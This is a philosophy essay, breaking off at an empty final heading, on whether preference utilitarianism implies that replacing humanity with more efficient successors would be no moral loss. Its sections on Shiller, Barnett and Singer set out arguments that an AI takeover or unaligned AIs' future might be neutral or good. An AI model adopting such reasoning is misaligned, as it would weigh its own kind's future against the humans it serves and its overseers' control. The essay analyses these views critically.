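# Does Preference Utilitarianism Imply That Replacing Humanity with More Efficient Beings Would Be No Moral Loss?

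## What is being asked and what preference utilitarianism says

Preference utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, counted impartially, whether or not they are human. If another kind of being could satisfy far more preferences than humans can with the same land, energy and materials, the theory seems to rank a world full of those beings above a world full of humans. If these beings caused human extinction, that would then be no moral loss, and dreading it would be a prejudice in favour of one's own kind.

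Philosophers disagree about whether this follows, and some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "loss", "extinction" and even "human". The successors, the beings that would live in humanity's place, might be aliens, enhanced humans or machines. The inference depends on their efficiency, meaning how much preference satisfaction they get from a unit of resources. "Replacement" means human extinction followed by a world of such successors rather than by an empty world.

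### Two kinds of utilitarianism

Every utilitarian theory combines an account of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the one living it, with an instruction to produce as much of it as possible, giving no one extra weight. Hedonistic utilitarianism identifies well-being with pleasure, so the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain in sentient beings (those able to feel). Preference utilitarianism identifies it with getting what one wants. Economists did much to spread this second account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, they found pleasure hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, whereas people's choices could reveal their preferences.

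R. M. Hare developed preference utilitarianism at Oxford, and Peter Singer, whom Hare mentored, held it through three editions of his book *Practical Ethics*. According to the encyclopedia article *Peter Singer*, he stated in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek that he had become a hedonistic utilitarian. His earlier arguments still matter to the debate about replacement.

A case from Derek Parfit shows how the desire theory and hedonism differ. Someone meets a stranger who has what looks like a fatal disease, feels for him, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the well-wisher ever finding out. As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the standard version of the desire theory holds that a desire is fulfilled as soon as the desired thing happens, even if the person who had the desire never knows or feels anything. On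 this view, the recovery made the well-wisher's life go better. A hedonist would see no benefit to the well-wisher, since the recovery gave them no pleasure.

Parfit thought this implication of the desire theory implausible. Some desire theorists accept it, while others have tried to avoid it by restricting which desires count. One restriction counts only desires about oneself, which excludes a fan's strongest desire, that the team win. Another counts only desires whose fulfilment the person becomes aware of, which implies that a spouse's secret affair does someone no harm unless they find out. The dispute matters here because the wish that humanity should go on is largely a wish about a time when the wisher will be dead. An unrestricted preference theory can count that wish, whereas a hedonistic theory can count only the comfort or dread that people feel while they are alive.

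The theories also object to killing for different reasons. In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) quotes Singer's statement of the preference view, which holds that acting against any being's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it, so killing a person who wants to live is wrong, other things being equal. For the hedonist, a painless killing is bad because it prevents future pleasure, and a new being could supply as much. Singer thought a major advantage of the preference view was that it seemed to protect people from being replaced in this way. But it protects them only if contrary preferences don't outweigh theirs, and very efficient successors would have a very large number of contrary preferences.

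A hedonistic version of this inference comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* describes the argument that if AIs could feel much more pleasure than humans and exist in much greater numbers, the most efficient way to maximise wellbeing would be to channel all resources to them, even if this deprived people. The same reasoning applies if pleasure is replaced with satisfied preferences, though the parallel may not hold once the preferences people already have are considered.

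### Choices inside the theory

Two people can both be preference utilitarians and still disagree about replacement, because the theory leaves several things open.

One choice a preference utilitarian faces is which version of a person's preferences to count. John Harsanyi, an economist in this tradition, distinguished actual preferences, which show in what people choose and say, from informed preferences. Ng quotes his definition of informed preferences as the ones a person would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. Heathwood's example is a man who craves a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would prefer not to eat it, so counting informed preferences gives the right result. But it also leaves room for dispute about replacement, since a defender can say that people who really understood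 the successors would stop minding about them, and an opponent can say that they would mind just as much.

Another question is whether beings who do not yet exist count. On the total view, as Singer puts it in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), one should maximise total utility even if the best way to do so is to create sentient beings who would not otherwise have existed. The prior-existence view counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, the utility of machines that would have to be built to replace us is no reason to build them. Aliens already on their way here do count, but descendants they could have only by taking our planet do not.

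The last question is whether creating a preference and then satisfying it makes the world better. On the credit view, it does. On the debit view, a new preference counts as a negative until it is satisfied, and satisfying it only brings the total back to where it was.

Preference utilitarianism does not by itself imply that replacing humanity with more efficient beings would be no moral loss. That conclusion also requires something like the total view together with the credit view, and neither is part of the theory's definition.

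### Three things "no moral loss" can mean

Someone who says that replacement would be no moral loss may mean that the outcome would be no worse on balance, that nothing of value would be lost at all, or that nobody would be wronged. These claims are very different, but people often treat an argument for one as support for another.

Suppose that if humanity survives, satisfied human preferences contribute 100 units of value to the world. If successors kill everyone and take over, the killing thwarts preferences, above all the preference to go on living, and that counts for minus 50. The successors then satisfy preferences worth 1,000. On the total view and the credit view, the second world is worth 950 and the first is worth 100, so replacement is better by 850 and is no loss on balance. But there is still a real loss of 150 units, which the successors' 1,000 outweighs. It consists of the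 100 units that people would have enjoyed and the 50 units of harm done in killing them.

So even with every internal choice made in the successors' favour, preference utilitarianism supports only the claim about the balance, not the claim that nothing of value would be lost. The theory counts the murdered people's preferences, and they still count when a larger sum outweighs them. This also affects the charge of prejudice, because a person who grieves over the 150 is responding to something the theory recognises and need not be mistaken about the total.

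Whether anyone would be wronged is a different question, because it concerns the act rather than the resulting state of the world. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) asks whether a world in which humans survive is better than one with the same past in which they die out. He assumes that the answer is relevant to what we ought to do, but not that it is the only relevant consideration. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) likewise treats the step from "this outcome is better" to "this choice is obligatory" as an extra assumption, which she grants for the moment.

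A preference utilitarian always makes that assumption. If killing everyone led to the best available satisfaction of preferences, then on this theory it would be right, and the victims would have no remaining complaint. Someone who believes in rights can accept every number in the example and still reply that the victims were wronged. But that reply doesn't change the ranking of the two worlds, so it doesn't refute someone who claims only that the second world is better.

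### Going extinct and being extinct

The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die or stop having children, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least in so far as it causes suffering and cuts lives short against people's will. They disagree about whether anything else about extinction matters morally.

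Equivalence views, which Torres favours, hold that the badness of extinction is just the badness of Going Extinct, so a catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst catastrophe only because it has the most victims. Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is also bad, because happy lives will go unlived or because art, science and moral agency will end. Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, because life contains too much suffering or because humans do too much damage to the rest of nature. Most people who hold pro-extinctionist views still condemn killing to bring extinction about.

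Torres imagines a superintelligent machine that persuades everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years without violence. An equivalence theorist has no objection if the persuasion was honest. A pro-extinctionist would consider it very good news. A further-loss theorist sees a colossal tragedy, and the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick used even stronger language, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The language is this strong because the supposed further loss is so large. Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people may still live if humanity lasts another ten million years. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. He claimed that the difference between the second and third is much greater than the difference between the first and second, which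 seems less strange given Sagan's estimate.

Sagan's and Parfit's arguments assume that nobody exists after the last human. Replacement makes that assumption false and reverses what the total view implies. That view implies a greater further loss than any other theory if the world is left empty, but it may imply none if efficient successors supply the welfare that would otherwise be missing. Torres similarly notes in a footnote that some further-loss views are pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our own species.

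Preference utilitarianism also fits Torres's scheme a little awkwardly, because it makes the deaths harder to separate from their aftermath. Torres notes that an equivalence theorist's verdict on instant, painless extinction without warning may depend on whether death can harm the one who dies. For a preference utilitarian it can, because people wanted to go on living. Many of them also wanted humanity to go on. If wishes can fail after the wisher's death, as the case of the stranger suggests, then the later state of Being Extinct thwarts preferences that people held beforehand.

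### Who counts as human

People can agree that human extinction must not happen and still want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, traces this to two uses of the word "humanity". The narrow use means *Homo sapiens*, while the broad use also includes our successors, however different they are from us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great moral weight to the far future, include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

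Under Bostrom's definition, humanity includes any intelligent machine built on Earth, so a machine that killed every living person and carried on alone would not have caused human extinction. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the machine is part of humanity only if it counts as our descendant and matters morally as much as we do. Alien successors would not be part of humanity under either definition. The badness of eight billion deaths does not depend on which definition we use. As Torres points out, one can deny that the event is human extinction and still call it a horrible catastrophe.

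The broad definitions have some appeal. Mogensen asks the reader to picture a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and still psychologically much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, imagines the reverse case, in which a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason and the species survives without most of what people value about humanity. She concludes that humanity is human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if machines take over, even machines that can do everything we do. She includes the bodies because it matters to us, subjectively, that our own kind does these things. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value.

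Mogensen seems right that the choice of definition follows from one's ethics and so can't settle ethical questions. Someone who wants to preserve an existing thing of value will ask how closely the successors resemble us, while someone who cares about the values that govern the future will ask how the successors acquired their values. The inference about replacement is troubling only under the narrow definition. If the successors are human by definition, humanity has not gone extinct, and only the killing is left to dispute.

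### Four positions

Philosophers have taken four main positions on the inference. Some accept it, holding that what matters is how well lives go, not who lives them. Derek Shiller, quoted by Finneron-Burns, concludes that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with much better lives. Others keep preference utilitarianism but deny the inference, arguing, as Singer once did, that satisfying new preferences does not make up for thwarting existing ones. A third group, whose best-known member is Johann Frick, holds that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), which a sum of satisfied preferences leaves out. The remaining critics agree that utilitarianism has this implication and reject utilitarianism because of it. Contributors to the online thread *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments* discuss such objections as "replacement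 arguments".

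## The case that replacement would be no loss on balance

People who accept the inference argue that a world of efficient successors would contain more of what matters than a human world does, even after we count every human death in full. Their argument has five premises.

1. An outcome is better the more it satisfies preferences, and nothing else makes it better.
2. A satisfied preference counts equally whoever has it, so a successor's counts as much as an equally strong human one.
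3. Creating a new preference and satisfying it adds value to the world.
4. Successors would get more satisfaction than humans do from the same resources.
5. This gain would exceed the harm done in passing from a human world to a world of successors.

If all five are true, replacement is no loss on balance, and is in fact an improvement.

The first two premises are that only preference satisfaction counts and that it counts equally whoever has it. Together they make up preference utilitarianism, so anyone who denies either one rejects the theory.

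The claim that new satisfaction adds value is an addition to preference utilitarianism that combines the total view with the credit view. Many people accept something like it without noticing what it implies. Some defenders of humane farming say that eating a contented pig does no harm overall, because the farmer will breed another that would not otherwise have lived. In the text published by the National Humanities Center, Singer points out that if creating happy life is good, then presumably it is good for the planet to hold as many happy beings as it can. If the aim is to fill the planet with satisfied lives, it is hard to see why they should be human if another kind of being needs less room.

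The last two premises are also additions, and they depend on facts that can't be derived from any moral theory. Whether successors would be more efficient depends on what they need and want. Whether the gain would exceed the harm depends on how people die or dwindle in number, how much they mind, and how long the successors last.

### The sums

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources per century. A human life uses 10 units and yields 50 points of satisfaction, so the resources support 100 humans, who yield 5,000 points. A successor's life uses 1 unit and also yields 50 points, so the same resources support 1,000 successors, who yield 50,000 points. Killing the 100 humans thwarts preferences worth 10,000 points, but only once.

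| | Humans continue | Successors replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Lives per century | 100 | 1,000 |
| Satisfaction per century | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Thwarted preferences, once | 0 | −10,000 |
| Total for the first century | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Total for ten centuries | 50,000 | 490,000 |

In this example, a successor is no better off than a human, since each life yields 50 points. The successors' total is higher only because there are more of them. The totals would be the same if the successors instead needed as much as we do and each enjoyed ten times the satisfaction.

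These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, the harm occurs once and the gain recurs every century. If the killing were ten times as bad, at 100,000 points, replacement would be far worse over the first century but better overall before the end of the third.

The same contrast means that the successors need not be much more efficient. Let *e* be the satisfaction they get from one unit of resources, where humans get 5, and let *n* be the number of centuries. Replacement is better on balance when 1,000*en* − 10,000 is greater than 5,000*n*, which simplifies to *e* > 5 + 10/*n*. Over one century the successors must be more than three times as efficient as humans. Over ten centuries an advantage of just over 20 per cent is enough, and over a hundred centuries just over 2 per cent. Anyone who expects a long future and accepts the other premises should therefore favour replacement by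 beings only slightly more efficient than we are. This result follows from the premises, though opponents find it appalling.

A defender of humanity who accepts this framework has few replies. Assigning a larger one-off harm to replacement only delays the date by which it produces more value overall, unless the harm is too large for any realistic future to outweigh. Denying that new satisfaction adds value is much more effective, because it removes the 50,000 points altogether.

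### Replacement without killing

The example includes 10,000 points of harm because somebody kills 100 people. Derek Shiller tries to make the case without any killing. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) defends what he calls the Artificial Replacement Thesis: once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He frames this in terms of well-being without saying what well-being consists in, so a preference utilitarian and a hedonist can both use the argument.

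He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love, and that we can fairly easily avoid giving them our vices. He argues that humans age, treat one another cruelly and have desires that nothing could fulfil because evolution shaped us to survive and not to be happy, and that a designer would have no reason to copy these traits.

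Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He argues for it from a principle that most people already accept, that we should not benefit ourselves by sacrificing far greater benefits to future generations. By that principle, it is wrong to heat the planet for our own economic gain. Yet a different energy policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who inherit the hot planet would not have existed under the cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Shiller says the reason it is wrong must be that we chose a lower level of well-being overall. If so, we should have a matching reason to choose a higher level.

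Someone might reply that making the future worse is an act, whereas failing to improve it only allows something to happen. Shiller finds this distinction suspect. He adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects will do some good and some harm, so if only the harms counted, we might have to give up policies that are good on the whole.

Shiller then draws on the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's view that parents choosing among the children they could have should select the one they expect to have the best life. He argues that if artificial offspring would have better lives than biological children, parents have the same reason to choose them, and he thinks it irrelevant that they are made of silicon.

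On his view, humanity would end by generational replacement, or by each generation being much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not defend imposing extinction on people against their wishes or ask anyone to commit suicide. Because people may have a right to reproduce as they choose, he leaves open whether we would be obliged to replace ourselves, and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do as a species.

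Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes lives better, because achievement needs obstacles. He agrees that it may, but thinks humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery, and says designers could give artificial creatures whatever limitations would do them good, including mortality or bad luck in love. The second objection is that we could perfect ourselves instead. He replies that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't made to be easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need food, space and property that artificial creatures might not. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that if the species is valuable in itself, a token number of humans in small communities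 would preserve that value.

This last reply weakens the case for extinction, because if a few small communities would use almost no resources, the argument supports only a very large transfer of resources. The Future Beneficence Principle also applies only when the sacrifice required of us is comparatively small, and Shiller says little to show that it would be. For many people, giving up children would be among the largest sacrifices of their lives, and artificial offspring might not make up for it. He can reply that even a large sacrifice is small compared with a perpetual utopia, but then the principle demands much more than the one about global warming that made it plausible.

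Shiller's restriction to peaceful means doesn't come from adding up satisfaction either. Suppose the 100 humans in the example live out the first century using all the resources and have no children, and the successors take over in the second. Over two centuries this yields 55,000 points, minus whatever frustration people feel about the end of their kind. Killing everyone at the start yields 90,000. With these numbers a strict maximiser would prefer killing everyone, because waiting a century loses more points than the killing does. Shiller rules it out because he cares about more than the total, which makes his position easier to accept but weaker evidence for what preference utilitarianism implies.

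Shiller acknowledges that people may treat his argument as a *reductio*, rejecting its assumptions because they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, maintain that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. Shiller thinks the first objection is reasonable but does not address the moral question, and he calls the last an extreme view with few adherents. He suspects that attachment to our own species explains much of the resistance to his argument.

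An older argument for voluntary replacement rests on moral behaviour rather than efficiency. Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species, and that evolution built some of our worst behaviour into us, so education will not remove it. He concludes that we should build machines with "the better angels of our nature" and then let them replace us. On this argument, the machines deserve the planet because they would behave better, even if they used as many resources as we do. A preference utilitarian can count better behaviour in favour of replacement only to the extent that it thwarts fewer preferences, including those of other animals.

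### Successors who do not share our preferences

Shiller imagines successors that people have carefully designed to live well, whereas Matthew Barnett considers machines whose aims nobody intended. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett asks how bad it would be, morally, if the future belonged to unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not share human preferences. Alignment is the work of making AIs share those preferences. Barnett has since co-founded an AI company, Mechanize, and acknowledges that he stands to profit from AI, though he says he formed his views earlier.

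He reasons that for a total utilitarian, a being matters if it is conscious (on the hedonistic version) or has preferences (on the preference version). Neither version requires the being's preferences to resemble ours. AIs will presumably try to get what they want whether or not we want the same things, so giving them human preferences doesn't by itself increase the amount of satisfaction in the world. He compares an AI's desire to make a paperclip with a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. He doesn't find the desire for the watch significantly more worthy in itself, because what matters to him is that a desire is satisfied.

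This argument would fail if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, or more likely to fill the universe with beings who have good lives. Barnett doubts both. On the second point, he observes that few humans are total utilitarians. Most favour leaving wild habitats alone, however much animals suffer there, and when people bring other conscious beings into existence in large numbers, it is often to eat them. AIs might do better or worse by utilitarian standards. He concludes that the value of alignment is very uncertain on the total utilitarian view, and plausibly close to neutral. This claim is weaker than Shiller's because it doesn't imply that we should bring about replacement.

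Barnett also uses the argument against Bostrom's claim that utilitarians should give the highest priority to reducing existential risk because a catastrophe could destroy the immense value of a future spread across the stars. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid but not for an AI takeover, since the AIs might build such a future themselves.

To make this seem less strange, he compares it with generational turnover. Barring major medical advances, everyone now alive will die, and people with somewhat different values will take their place. We don't usually regard that as the end of all value. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he says he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would give some to human children who did not share his exact values. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026) draws a comparison with the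 arrival of farming. To a tribe of hunter-gatherers, farming threatened everything that mattered, and for many tribes it did bring violence and the end of their culture. But the tribe was only part of the world, and he thinks the same is true of the human species.

The comparison with generations shows that the world can remain good after all its inhabitants are replaced, but not that the way they are replaced is unimportant. People in each generation normally get to live out their lives, and many want their children to outlive them. A sudden takeover would cut lives short and defeat that wish, so a preference utilitarian has to count large harms against it that ordinary generational turnover does not involve.

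Barnett doesn't deny this, and he isn't indifferent to human deaths. He says that AI violence against humans would be "a terrible tragedy", and he predicts peaceful coexistence. He writes in his comments that human extinction would be very bad but would not mean losing all value in the universe. In terms of the example, he insists on the 10,000 points of harm and denies only that the 50,000 must be zero.

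### What his critics replied

Some of the best replies to Barnett accept total utilitarianism but dispute his guess about the successors. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, who works on alignment, offered a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism. If AIs inherit human values and give each set equal weight, utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the influence over the future. If the AIs' values are instead drawn at random from the million, utilitarianism will probably not be among them, and its expected share is a millionth. So anyone who wants the future to contain a lot of utilitarian value should prefer to keep the values we have.

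Barnett answered that whether a being is utilitarian is not a matter of chance. Creating many good experiences is a simple aim, and if most humans are only mildly attracted to it, other intelligent beings could easily be attracted to it as much or more. The critic replied that some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs might lack any of these. Barnett conceded that there are weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than AIs. The critic seems right that humans would be more utilitarian, but the thousandfold gap comes entirely from assuming that AIs' values are drawn at random. AIs that learn from an enormous quantity of human writing would not get their values that way.

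A preference utilitarian has reason to care whether the successors are utilitarians, even though their preferences count whatever they are, because efficiency depends on what beings do with their resources as well as on what they could do. Suppose that the successors in the example devote 95 per cent of everything to a monument that gives almost none of them any satisfaction. The remaining 50 units support 50 successors, who yield 2,500 points, half of what humans would have produced, even though each successor can live well on very little.

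Another commenter argued that most of the value in a very large future would come from people who deliberately try to create it, and little as a by-product of ordinary economic activity. Even a minority of such people might achieve a great deal. If 90 per cent of humanity competed for fancy land on Earth and the best-looking stars, the other 10 per cent could buy most of the computing power cheaply and use it to run good lives. The commenter guessed that leaving the future to other humans would reduce its value by a factor of 5 to 20, and leaving it to unaligned AIs by a factor of 20 to 100.

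Barnett replied that consumption already consists in satisfying preferences, and that an AI that selfishly makes itself happy produces as much value as one that makes another AI happy. For a preference utilitarian, this is a good but incomplete answer. The commenter measured value by what they would endorse after long reflection, which may differ from the impartial satisfaction of preferences, so their estimated factors do not apply to preference utilitarianism. But the commenter also pointed out that selfish beings have little reason to create many others. The example assumes 1,000 successors, and if the first ten prefer to keep all the resources, the other 990 may never be created.

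Another reply is that caution favours keeping humans in control. If AIs turn out to be better at producing value, we can hand over the future later, whereas we cannot undo our own extinction. Barnett objects that this gives human judgement an unjustified privilege, and that if we wait, people now alive will die without the medical advances that AI might bring. Even so, everyone should be unsure whether the successors would be more efficient, so the asymmetry gives us some reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on whether a future humanity would hand over when it ought to, and people who fear for their survival might well refuse.

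One objector argued that the future is so large that even a tiny difference in value between a human future and an AI future would outweigh every effect on people now alive, so Barnett would need the two to match to within less than one part in a billion. Barnett answered that this calculation assumes preventing a takeover would secure human control for billions of years, when it would probably only delay the loss of control for a period that is brief by astronomical standards. His answer reduces the stakes but hardly removes them, because even a 1 per cent chance that prevention would work permanently makes the expected difference 1 per cent of an astronomical number. But nobody knows which future would be better, and this does help Barnett, because the size of the stakes is no reason to favour humans unless there is some reason to think the human future would be better.

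### Singer and the aliens

Peter Singer is the best-known philosopher to have endorsed something close to the conclusion. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer (2015) observes that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees and good for humans, and that whether it was good overall is debatable. He applies similar reasoning to intelligent machines, writing that our replacement by other conscious, intelligent beings would be "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". The machines might kill everyone now alive, but he thinks those deaths would be only a small fraction of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom associate with the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. He fears a machine hostile to well-being in general, rather than one hostile only to humans.

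Two years earlier, Beckstead, Singer and Wage had called human extinction "extremely bad" and urged efforts to reduce even small risks of it. The two statements are consistent if the earlier one is about extinction without successors.

Singer gave a blunter answer on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2023). Cowen imagined aliens coming to Earth who might do away with us and could be happier here than we are. He said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on their side. Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one."

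Singer's conditions were that the aliens be wiser than us, know how to make the world better for everyone, and give full weight to human interests instead of discounting them as we discount those of animals. They would also have to have concluded, correctly, that a better world unfortunately required us to go. Cowen then supposed that the aliens might not be wise, only happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still sided with them, arguing that their interests would now coincide with the universal good.

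So Singer's verdict did not depend on the aliens' wisdom, but it does require that total happiness be higher after counting human losses, and that human and alien happiness be comparable on one scale. When Cowen asked what would follow if there were no common scale, Singer said that he might try to use overall happiness anyway, and that if he couldn't, he would not know what to do. This is a large concession in practice, because no one facing an actual invasion would have the figures. Elsewhere in the conversation, Singer says that people who cannot be sure of the right outcome should sometimes follow rules of thumb.

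He also told Cowen that happy aliens in some unreachable part of the universe would not make human extinction any less of a loss. The aliens in the first case make up for our disappearance only because they create well-being that would not exist if we stayed.

By 2015 Singer had become a hedonistic utilitarian, and his answers to Cowen are all about happiness, so they don't directly show what a preference utilitarian should say. If the points in the example measure pleasure, and the aliens kill everyone painlessly and without warning, the 10,000 points for thwarted preferences disappear because nobody feels anything, and the first century yields 50,000 against 5,000. A preference utilitarian must still count the 10,000, however painless the deaths are. When Singer was a preference utilitarian, he denied that persons are replaceable.

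## The case that satisfying new preferences does not make up for thwarting existing ones

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer claims that persons are not replaceable, meaning that creating a new person cannot make up for the loss from killing an existing one. He defends this by denying that creating a preference and then satisfying it adds value to the world.

### Persons and merely conscious beings

Singer begins with animals. In the extract that the National Humanities Center published, he describes a merely conscious being as one that feels pleasure and pain and has immediate wants, but has no picture of itself in the future. It falls asleep expecting nothing to follow and wakes with no sense of having existed before. Singer argues that if someone painlessly killed a group of such animals in their sleep and created the same number of new ones that would otherwise never have lived, this would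 be no different, from the animals' perspective, from the original group waking up again. The killing thwarts no preference, and the new animals enjoy whatever the old ones would have enjoyed, so these animals are replaceable.

A person, in Singer's sense, is aware of existing over time and has desires for the future that extend beyond their next sleep, such as finishing a degree, having children or staying alive. Killing a person thwarts all of these desires. Singer imagines himself first as a person and then as a being that is not one. Only as a person would he have desires for the future that death would thwart, so he concludes that a person's death "inflicts a loss for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation".

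This distinction does not depend on species. Singer imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn child to serve as an organ donor. The clones are genetically altered so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's, and they live happily until they are painlessly killed. Anyone who defends eating contented pigs because the farmer will breed more must also defend this organ bank, unless they favour humans simply for being human. As McMahan recounts, Singer came to accept that human foetuses and newborn infants are replaceable, and was vilified for it. But machines or aliens with plans for their own future would be persons, and no more replaceable than we are.

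The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that few animals are merely conscious in this sense. A cow walking towards better grass already wants something she can get only if she lives long enough to reach it. Singer replied in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2011) that beings differ by degree in how far they look ahead, and that killing a being is more seriously wrong the more clearly and the further ahead it sees its own future. There is no obvious reason for this scale to stop at the human level. A being with plans for the next ten thousand years might have more to lose by dying than we do.

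### Hart's challenge and the debit view

The argument so far shows that killing a person does a harm that killing a merely conscious animal does not, but it doesn't show that new satisfactions can't outweigh that harm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this objection when he reviewed the first edition of *Practical Ethics*. Preference utilitarians aim to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, just as classical utilitarians aim to maximise happiness. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, Hart asked, why can't new preferences that we create for the purpose outweigh it too?

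Singer replied that satisfying a preference someone already has is very different from creating a preference and then satisfying it. Anyone who imagines being thirsty wants the thirst quenched, because thirst is a desire to drink. But we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. People do sometimes create desires on purpose, for example by taking a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner. Singer says they do this because they already want the pleasure that will follow. Without an earlier desire of this kind, he sees no value in creating a desire merely to satisfy it.

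Under the debit view, which Singer compares to keeping a ledger, creating a preference opens a debit, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. If the preference is never satisfied, the debit remains, and killing a person who wants to live makes that person's debits permanent. Satisfying a replacement's preferences cancels only the replacement's own debits, so it cannot make up for the victim's.

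Let *S* be the total strength of the satisfied preferences in a world and *U* the total strength of the unsatisfied ones. On the credit view, the world's value is *S* − *U*. On the debit view, it is −*U*, so it can never exceed zero.

The debit view explains two common beliefs that otherwise look inconsistent. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who will live in misery for a year or two and then die, but don't think anyone has a duty to conceive a child who will be happy. On the debit view, the miserable child has debits that nobody can cancel, whereas the happy child's debits cancel out.

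But the view also has to treat creating a preference as bad in itself. Suppose creating one were neutral. Satisfying a preference that somebody else created is surely good, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the same person creates and satisfies it. If it doesn't matter, then creating a preference and satisfying it adds value, as the credit view holds. Singer can avoid this conclusion only by saying that creating the preference did some harm, which satisfying it repairs.

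Singer's examples also pose a difficulty. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, notes that Singer makes the value of creating and satisfying a desire depend on whether the whole experience will be desirable. Persson thinks this sounds like hedonistic utilitarianism and finds it hard to reconcile with the ledger. The complaint seems fair, since the reason to take the walk before dinner is that it makes dinner more pleasant. An example without pleasure would be a better test.

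### The addictive drug

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines telling someone that he is about to improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if they didn't fulfil it within an hour. This will never happen, because they will always have ample supplies of the drug. The injections will give no pleasure, and the rest of each day will go on as before.

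Most people would refuse the offer, and would regret the addiction if someone forced it on them. But the regret might be mild compared with the daily craving. In that case, a theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts unsatisfied ones implies that the drug makes the person's life better. If the wish to be free of the addiction counts for minus 1,000, and each morning's satisfied craving counts for plus 10, the total reaches zero after a hundred days and is positive from then on. Parfit finds this implausible, and he seems right.

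The calculation in favour of replacing humanity has the same structure. It weighs one large harm against an indefinitely recurring gain, the satisfaction of desires that nobody had before. On the debit view, the gain does not outweigh the harm in either case. Each injection cancels the debit created by that morning's craving, leaving only the person's thwarted wish not to be an addict.

Parfit draws a different lesson from the case. He first considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. This fails because someone in agony strongly desires to be out of that state and would prefer not to have that desire, so the revised theory would imply that agony isn't bad for them. He instead proposes counting only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. The addict has a global preference not to be addicted, even with the morning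 cravings taken into account.

On Parfit's solution, the cravings add nothing because the addict doesn't want a life that contains them. That is no reason to think new satisfied preferences never add value, since the successors, unlike the addict, might be very glad of their lives. So a defender of replacement can accept Parfit's verdict on the drug and still hold that a thousand successors who endorse their lives make the world better. The drug case is strong evidence against counting every satisfied desire as a gain, but weaker evidence for the debit view.

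Parfit's solution does not restore the argument for replacement. It compares different lives that one person might lead by asking which that person would prefer. He uses it to explain why fifty excellent years could be better than an endless life that is barely worth living, although the endless life would eventually contain more satisfied desires. But a population doesn't have preferences about its whole history in the way a person has preferences about a whole life. We therefore can't use the method to judge whether a world with a thousand contented successors is better than a world with a hundred humans, or with nobody.

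### Fehige's antifrustrationism

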